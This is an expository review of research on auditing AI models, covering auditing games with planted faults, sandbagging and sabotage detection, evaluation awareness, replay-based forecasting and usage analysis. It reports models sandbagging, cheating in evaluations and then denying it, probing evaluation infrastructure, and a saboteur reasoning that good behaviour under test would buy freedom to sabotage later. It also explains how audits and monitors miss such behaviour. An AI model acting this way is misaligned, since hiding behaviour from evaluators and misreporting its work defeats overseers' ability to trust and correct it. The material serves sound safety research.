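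Three of the tools change the format in which the model writes. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in two forms, one where the agent wrote its own prompts and one where a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

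| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, prompts in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

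Some of the tools made audits worse, and the batches helped much more than the underlying techniques did. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent does with it. One cause was that agents sometimes ignored a tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

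Summaries from Petri, a program in which one AI model holds many probing conversations with another, helped auditing agents find one fault but distracted them from another. Agents that read the summaries found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They asked the model far fewer questions themselves, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

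Agents also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the visible tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into nameable features, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, agents went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. But for a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because its features led the agent to ask about AI policy.

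Confirming a suspected fault is generally easier than thinking of it. When Anthropic told one of its agents which behaviour to look for, the agent built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. So if a reader who already knows the answer can see it in a tool's output, that is weak evidence that the tool will help an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may narrow the gap, and the best agents available in late 2026 are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

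The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these harder models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat. Text completion in batches succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of the easier models, so a benchmark limited to those models would have given a very favourable impression of that tool.

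### Clean models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for wrong guesses. An auditor could therefore do quite well by guessing ten behaviours for every model. An experiment must also include models without a planted fault to test whether auditors can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could distinguish two clean models from three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor who does similar work in the company's real audits examined all five with the help of an automated agent and classified every one correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 per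 cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the clean models, though the clean models still raised some red flags.

The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It generated about 2,100 test conversations and almost always identified the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations. But it left the evidence against the other two saboteurs out of its overall report, and their average scores were similar to those of the clean models. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Nobody could have recovered it from the averages alone, because further analysis can't restore information that averaging has removed (the data-processing inequality).

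These saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder game at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Auditors had to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities by doing badly on a test. If a model did this on a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three clean models, which had odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious.

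The auditors then had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the clean models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer might therefore be able to remove this kind of underperformance without knowing which models had it. Taylor and colleagues note that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

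Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did estimate one. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, and a customer could use this to remove its safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones. An agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The share of harmful models it caught depends on how many false alarms the company will accept:

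| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, training data and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent's detection rate with all its tools, the headline result, was 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. But each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of benign models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. Avoiding that one false alarm would cut detection to 6.2 per cent, which makes the headline result fragile. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the benign models, because harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

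Most flags can be false when faults are rare, as with the classifier that flags unsafe answers. If one in 1,000 fine-tuned models were harmful, about 19 in 20 flags would be false at the headline rates. Such an audit could still help decide which models a person should examine, but it would not be suitable for blocking customers automatically.

### Whether auditors need more than queries

In 2024, most outside auditors of leading models could only send queries, and Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why this was not enough. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can find failures by sending queries, but they cannot confirm that a model has none.

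Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with white-box access could use a model's internal calculations to construct inputs that make it fail, and could fine-tune it to bring out suppressed abilities. Auditors could also look for evidence that a fault is absent. To test whether a chatbot panders to users' political views, for example, they could check whether those views are detectable in its internal activity. If not, the chatbot is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have what they called outside-the-box access, to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

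Several later experiments support the claim that queries alone are a weak way to find a planted fault. Black-box attempts failed to expose Anthropic's rebuilt version of the hidden-objective model, and the company's auditing agents relied on interpretability tools and training-data search to solve the original game. In Egler and colleagues' study, questions alone caught almost nothing.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much auditors need to know before their queries can expose a hidden loyalty. They trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only in conversations with users who already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations. Five fixed black-box techniques never exposed the loyalty when auditors knew only that a model might have one, and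 they also failed when auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 per cent.

Each technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so zero detections in one set is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. Zero detections across all five techniques and three levels of knowledge is much stronger evidence that the rate is low. Lamerton and Roger also ran the techniques on untrained versions of the models and found no false detections. But when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits, and the trained version did so in 40 per cent. Without the untrained model for comparison, an auditor might have mistaken an ordinary weakness for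 a secret loyalty.

Evidence of the loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, sampled 100 from each mixture and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven top-rated examples were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three top-rated examples was. These numbers are small, and a careful attacker might write examples that look innocent, but an auditor who read the flagged conversations would have had a lead that the black-box techniques did not provide.

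In other experiments, black-box tools worked better. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. When they made a model begin its reply with words such as "My secret is:", an AI auditor identified the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of three settings. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. The task was easier than a real audit because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. In one setting, it only had to decide whether the model took its user to be male or female.

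In AuditBench, too, the three best tools were black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but reduced it by three to four points on models with the stronger concealment training. In the sandbagging game, white-box probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger but also raised false alarms about clean models.

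These findings weaken the case for interpretability tools more than the case for access. An auditor with a model's weights can still use every black-box technique, and the kinds of access that helped most, the training data and permission to train the model, were also on Casper and colleagues' list. The successful black-box tools (prefilling, user sampling and raw text completion) all require control over the format of the conversation, which a public chat product may not offer. An outsider with only a chat window is closer to AuditBench's plain-chat agent, which found the behaviour about a third of the time.

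None of these experiments really tests the claim that white-box access could show that a fault is absent. Testing it would require a method that reliably identifies sound models, and the probes' false alarms suggest that auditors did not yet have one in 2025.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to audit a model would be to ask it whether it has done anything wrong. Auditing games are a poor test of whether this works, because researchers usually train the models not to admit to the planted trait. A better test is to ask a model about misbehaviour that nobody planted but that appears in a record of its actions.

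AISI published such a test in July 2026. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer environment while following certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the scope of the task, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. An AI monitor checked the full record of each attempt. AISI had tested the monitor on known examples of cheating, but the monitor may still have missed some cases, so the reported rates are minimums.

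AISI, Britain's safety institute, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 per cent. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

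Models often reported what they had done but described it as allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. An auditor who knows the rules can still use such an answer. A denial is much less useful. If a model cheated in 14 per cent of attempts, denied it in half of those cases and never falsely confessed, a denial would lower the probability that it had cheated only from 14 per cent to about 8 per cent. Admissions can also be false, as the steered models in AuditBench show.

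The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI relies on its monitor and on people reading the transcripts to catch cheating, so for now records of what a model did are better evidence of cheating than the model's own account.

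### How planted faults differ from natural ones

An audit's score in a game indicates its accuracy in real use only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones, and sometimes they are easier. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow trait changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that developed gradually might be more spread out. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on one of those two kinds. Their later results are less favourable to the tools.

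Planted faults can also be harder to find than faults that develop on their own. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that began sandbagging on its own might plan it in words that an auditor could read. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which would make it harder to catch.

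The auditors have an advantage in these games too. They know that someone may have planted something, and often roughly what kind of thing, so they have reason to keep looking after a week without results, when a real auditor might sign off. Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how valuable a hint can be, since there were no detections without the politician's name and a few with it. The scoring can also be unfair to auditors. AuditBench's models kept any faults the original model had, and an agent that reported one of those, however serious, would get no credit.

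A final difference is whether the model behaves normally during an audit. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise an audit and behave well in it, and they list this as future work. But in one test conversation, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that an unauthorised request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. The auditor could identify this model as a saboteur partly because it could read the model's reasoning.

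## Experiments comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in use

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with the public, in which case the result describes only its behaviour under test. Similarly, a speed camera can measure every passing car correctly and still give a poor idea of speeds on the rest of the road, because drivers who know about it slow down.

The size of the error depends on how often the model detects a test and how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot classifies 80 per cent of an auditor's questions and 5 per cent of real customers' questions as tests. It gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of the questions it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of the rest. The auditor will then measure an unsafe answer rate of 3.6 per cent, while the rate for customers is 9.6 per cent.

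In general, let *a* be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests and *b* the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let *m*₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and *m*₀ its rate when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike,

rate under test − rate in use = (*a* − *b*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

The error is zero if suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, or if the model suspects a test equally often under test and in use. Some researchers have tried to measure how suspicion affects behaviour, and others have tried to build tests that a model can't tell apart from real use.

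### Ways to measure recognition

The most direct method is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and put this question to nine leading models. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

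*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and material. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When asked about the motive behind conversations from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the aim was to measure performance, but it identified the same conversations as tests about nine times in ten when asked where they came from.

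The score also depends on which real conversations are used for comparison. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those written by other models. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

Another method is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This gives a minimum for how often the model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without writing so, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues treat direct questions as giving a maximum, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

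*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It counts a broader kind of reasoning called metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how someone might grade the answer. A keyword search would miss some of it. During training, OpenAI's model o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, and the researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review.

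Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look there for evidence that the model distinguishes tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. This shows that information about the difference is present in the model, but not that it affects the model's answers.

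Williams and colleagues applied three of these measures to GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify complete conversations, and they used automated monitors to search its reasoning for metagaming and for mentions of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
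|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 may have recognised anywhere from about 27 to nearly 100 per cent of the scheming tests while taking them. The high figures in the first column seem to come mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

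### What recent models write about tests

Statements about tests became more common as o3's training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This part came before any safety training and aimed only to make o3 more capable. Over its course, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

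Anthropic did not fully report how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in three invented scenarios about crimes such as blackmail. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

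Published figures for 2026 models show mentions of being tested falling and then rising. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research found mentions of an alignment test in 43 per cent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent of samples from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mentioned tests much more often than Sol. Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it could recognise tests more often than it mentions them. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how often they recognise tests, because the models differ in how much of their reasoning they write down.

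Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed in Astra were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. A test that the model always recognises measures only *m*₁, its behaviour when it suspects a test. *m*₁ is informative about real use only if we also know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

### Experiments that change awareness

Simple comparisons between models that mention tests and models that do not can mislead. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of that training period and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In another, where o3 learns that a high score will count against it, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Metagaming and misaligned actions rose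 or fell together in both tests, but the later training changed many things at once, so neither result shows that one caused the other.

To test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and hold everything else fixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, then added or removed passages about being tested in the models' reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), reasoning about a test reduced the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement after the anti-scheming training may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

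Later experiments of this kind have had conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes two of them. In one, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, similar changes to the reasoning of open models had little effect on their answers. In the other, by Aranguri and Bloom, mentions of a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. The paper also describes a study in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though their reasoning did not mention a test.

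Editing the reasoning can therefore miss part of the effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams isolated this problem by training models to adopt a harmless habit of writing type hints (short notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings, by 7.0 per cent in the main model and 65.3 per cent in a smaller one.

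Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed the models' internal representations instead. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with reasoning about tests, and edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken it. They then gave each model 150 harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript from Stanford University, and counted how often it carried them out:

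| Model | Unedited | Edited to suspect tests less | Edited to suspect tests more |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Edits that increased suspicion of being tested made QwQ and Distill-Qwen comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because they treated the requests as having no real consequences. Qwen3's rate doubled when its suspicion was reduced, so ordinary testing may have made that model look safer than it was. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise (Qwen3's rise from 20.1 to 22.2 per cent is about three requests). The edits that reduced suspicion were up to five times as strong as those that increased it, and a large edit to a model's weights can affect more than its target. The edits made no significant difference on two other sets of harmful requests, where another AI model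 judged whether the answers complied.

All three unedited models complied much more often when the request named "Test University" instead of a real university. QwQ's compliance rate rose from 36.2 to 69.7 per cent. An auditor who uses obviously invented names may therefore overestimate how often a model would help with real harm.

Behaviour also seems to depend on the purpose that a model's reasoning attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared cases where Qwen3's reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions with cases where it described the user as testing its limits. Compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the ability cases. This is a correlation, but it is one possible explanation for why awareness of being tested can shift behaviour in either direction.

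In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a further collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of purpose more directly. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

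Experiments on commercial models have so far found smaller or more specific effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but there was little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models whose recognition of tests had not been suppressed. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had "shown only modest behavioral effects".

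The difference *m*₁ − *m*₀ thus varies in size and direction between models and between kinds of test, so an auditor can't correct a score by a standard amount. The auditor can instead make *a* equal *b* by using test cases that look no more like tests to the model than real conversations do.

### Tests built from real conversations

One approach is to disguise existing tests. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes a method that scores how realistic each test prompt seems to a model, rewrites the prompt to resemble real use without changing its meaning, and compares answers to the two versions. On 371 role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average realism score by about 30 per cent.

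OpenAI instead tests new models on real conversations, using a method from Williams and colleagues. It removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and separate AI graders count the known kinds. OpenAI uses the resulting rates as forecasts and checks them after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

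GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these replays as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations, so *a* and *b* were almost equal. But GPT-5.2 had written the earlier parts of those conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues its predecessor's conversations, and it may be more likely to classify them as tests. Li and colleagues found that who originally wrote a conversation still affected ratings after they had regenerated the last nine messages. However, the largest differences they report are between companies rather than between versions of one company's model.

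The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half from one GPT-5 model to the next. OpenAI's replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while its older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. For example, the replays predicted that hateful content would rise from 14 to 25 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, and it rose from 18 to 39. They also predicted that sexual content would fall slightly, but it rose from 89 to 110.

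Predicting the exact rate was harder. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They compared these forecasts with a simple rule that every kind of misbehaviour would continue at the previous model's rate. The replay forecasts were closer for 11 of 20 kinds, about what chance would give, and their average score was no better. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, but nobody knows before release which kinds those will be.

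Replays can also find faults that no one has thought to test for. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. GPT-5.1 later showed a fault that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their audit of replayed conversations would have detected this before release, but they showed this only in hindsight and only for one fairly common fault.

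Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. In 64 per cent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. An outsider could use this as a rough check on a company's claims, though probably not to decide whether one model is slightly safer than another.

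### What replayed conversations cannot cover

A replay can only measure behaviour in the kinds of conversation that the operator has already recorded and is allowed to use. OpenAI's main study left out business customers, developers' direct use of the models, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will start using it in ways that the old conversations don't contain. Use also changes without a new model. In the median case, the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single GPT-5 model was deployed than between one model and the next.

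Each replay also covers only one reply. An agent working for hours may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, and a harmful plan may be visible only in the whole sequence. In a later account of long-running models, OpenAI argued that tests should match real tasks in length as well as subject matter.

Live tools also make it difficult to replay old conversations. Suppose the pharmacy wanted to test a new model on a conversation in which the chatbot had checked the stock of a medicine. The stock has since changed, and letting an untested model place orders in the live system could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues solve this by having another AI model imitate the tools.

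One experiment used a model to imitate coding sessions, drawing on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the model had little information, an AI judge that saw a real and an imitated session side by side mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But most operators do not keep such complete records, and a session that convinces one AI judge may still differ from a real one in ways that matter.

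### Improving a test score without improving the model

Developers use test results to improve their models, which can weaken the link between a score and the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave better in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores but did not improve their results in separate audits.

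Training material less similar to the test worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test is therefore better evidence when the developer has not trained the model on similar cases. To judge this, an auditor would need information about the training as well as a list of scores.

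OpenAI's account of long-running models is more encouraging. OpenAI reports that it turned real incidents into tests, and that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. However, it was also adding new monitoring at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the model.

OpenAI later built a test around an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified how the test related to the incident and to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

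### When agents work in groups

Most tests examine one model at a time, but operators increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments testing whether agents behave differently when they can see what others do. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

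Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

If those two rates held in other networks, the same model could cheat much more often in one network than in another. If one agent in ten were next to a cheat, about 6 per cent of all agents would cheat, and if half were, 23 per cent would. A test of single agents can't distinguish these cases, even if it uses realistic tasks and the model never suspects it is being tested. To estimate the rate for a team, an operator would have to test whole teams, including some in which one member has already cheated.

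## What operators learn from their own usage records

Operators have records of real use, so they don't need to imitate it. But a large chatbot receives millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and many of them contain details of people's health, work or relationships. Some operators therefore have AI models read the conversations, and let most of their staff see only counts and summaries.

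### One pipeline, step by step

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a pipeline that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. The pipeline sorts a large sample of conversations by subject, often into thousands of groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time.

Analysts first draw a random sample, either by picking conversations directly or by picking individual answers and taking the conversation each belongs to. Suppose one pharmacy customer asks a single question and another asks 20. The first method is equally likely to pick either conversation, while the second is up to 20 times as likely to pick the long one. If long conversations go wrong more often, the two methods will give different problem rates for the same traffic.

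Clio then extracts facets, or attributes, from each conversation. A simple program can count the turns, while a model identifies the language and writes a short summary of the request without private information. A message such as "My daughter Ana is four and has asthma, can I give her ibuprofen?" might become "asks about a painkiller for a child". This summary omits both the answer and the asthma, which matters to whether the answer was safe. No later step can recover these details from the summary, so an operator who wants to study the quality of answers has to include it as a facet at this stage.

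Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers such that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, with *k* chosen by the analyst. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, even if it covered several subjects, and an unusual conversation joins whichever group is nearest.

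Another model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description. Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a category such as writing and narrow it down to dark comedy. If a group is diverse, its title will either be vague or fit only some of its members.

Finally, Clio removes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. A model also checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation. These rules protect users but hide rare events. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a lethal combination of drugs to ten people, Clio would either remove those conversations as a small group or include them in a large group about drug interactions,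 where they would not stand out.

### How well the pipeline worked

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps separately and then together. Human reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some requests. Reviewers also examined 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

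For the combined test, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 subjects, so that they already knew the subject of each one. Clio put 94 per cent under the right subject. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84 per cent right. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to engage with such material affected both the test conversations and Clio's handling of them.

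These results are good, but the test was easier than Clio's normal work because the researchers supplied the correct list of subjects and Clio only had to match its groups to them. When Clio generated the broad categories itself, it put many questions about geopolitics into one that also covered computer problems. The test also had hundreds of conversations on each subject, so it provides little evidence about whether Clio would detect something that happened five times. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

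In a privacy test, an automated auditor found private information in about 10 per cent of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

Anthropic uses a different version for safety work, which keeps small groups and can link results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. This version revealed a set of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. Grouping hides some rare events, but it can also reveal a pattern that nobody would see by reading conversations one at a time.

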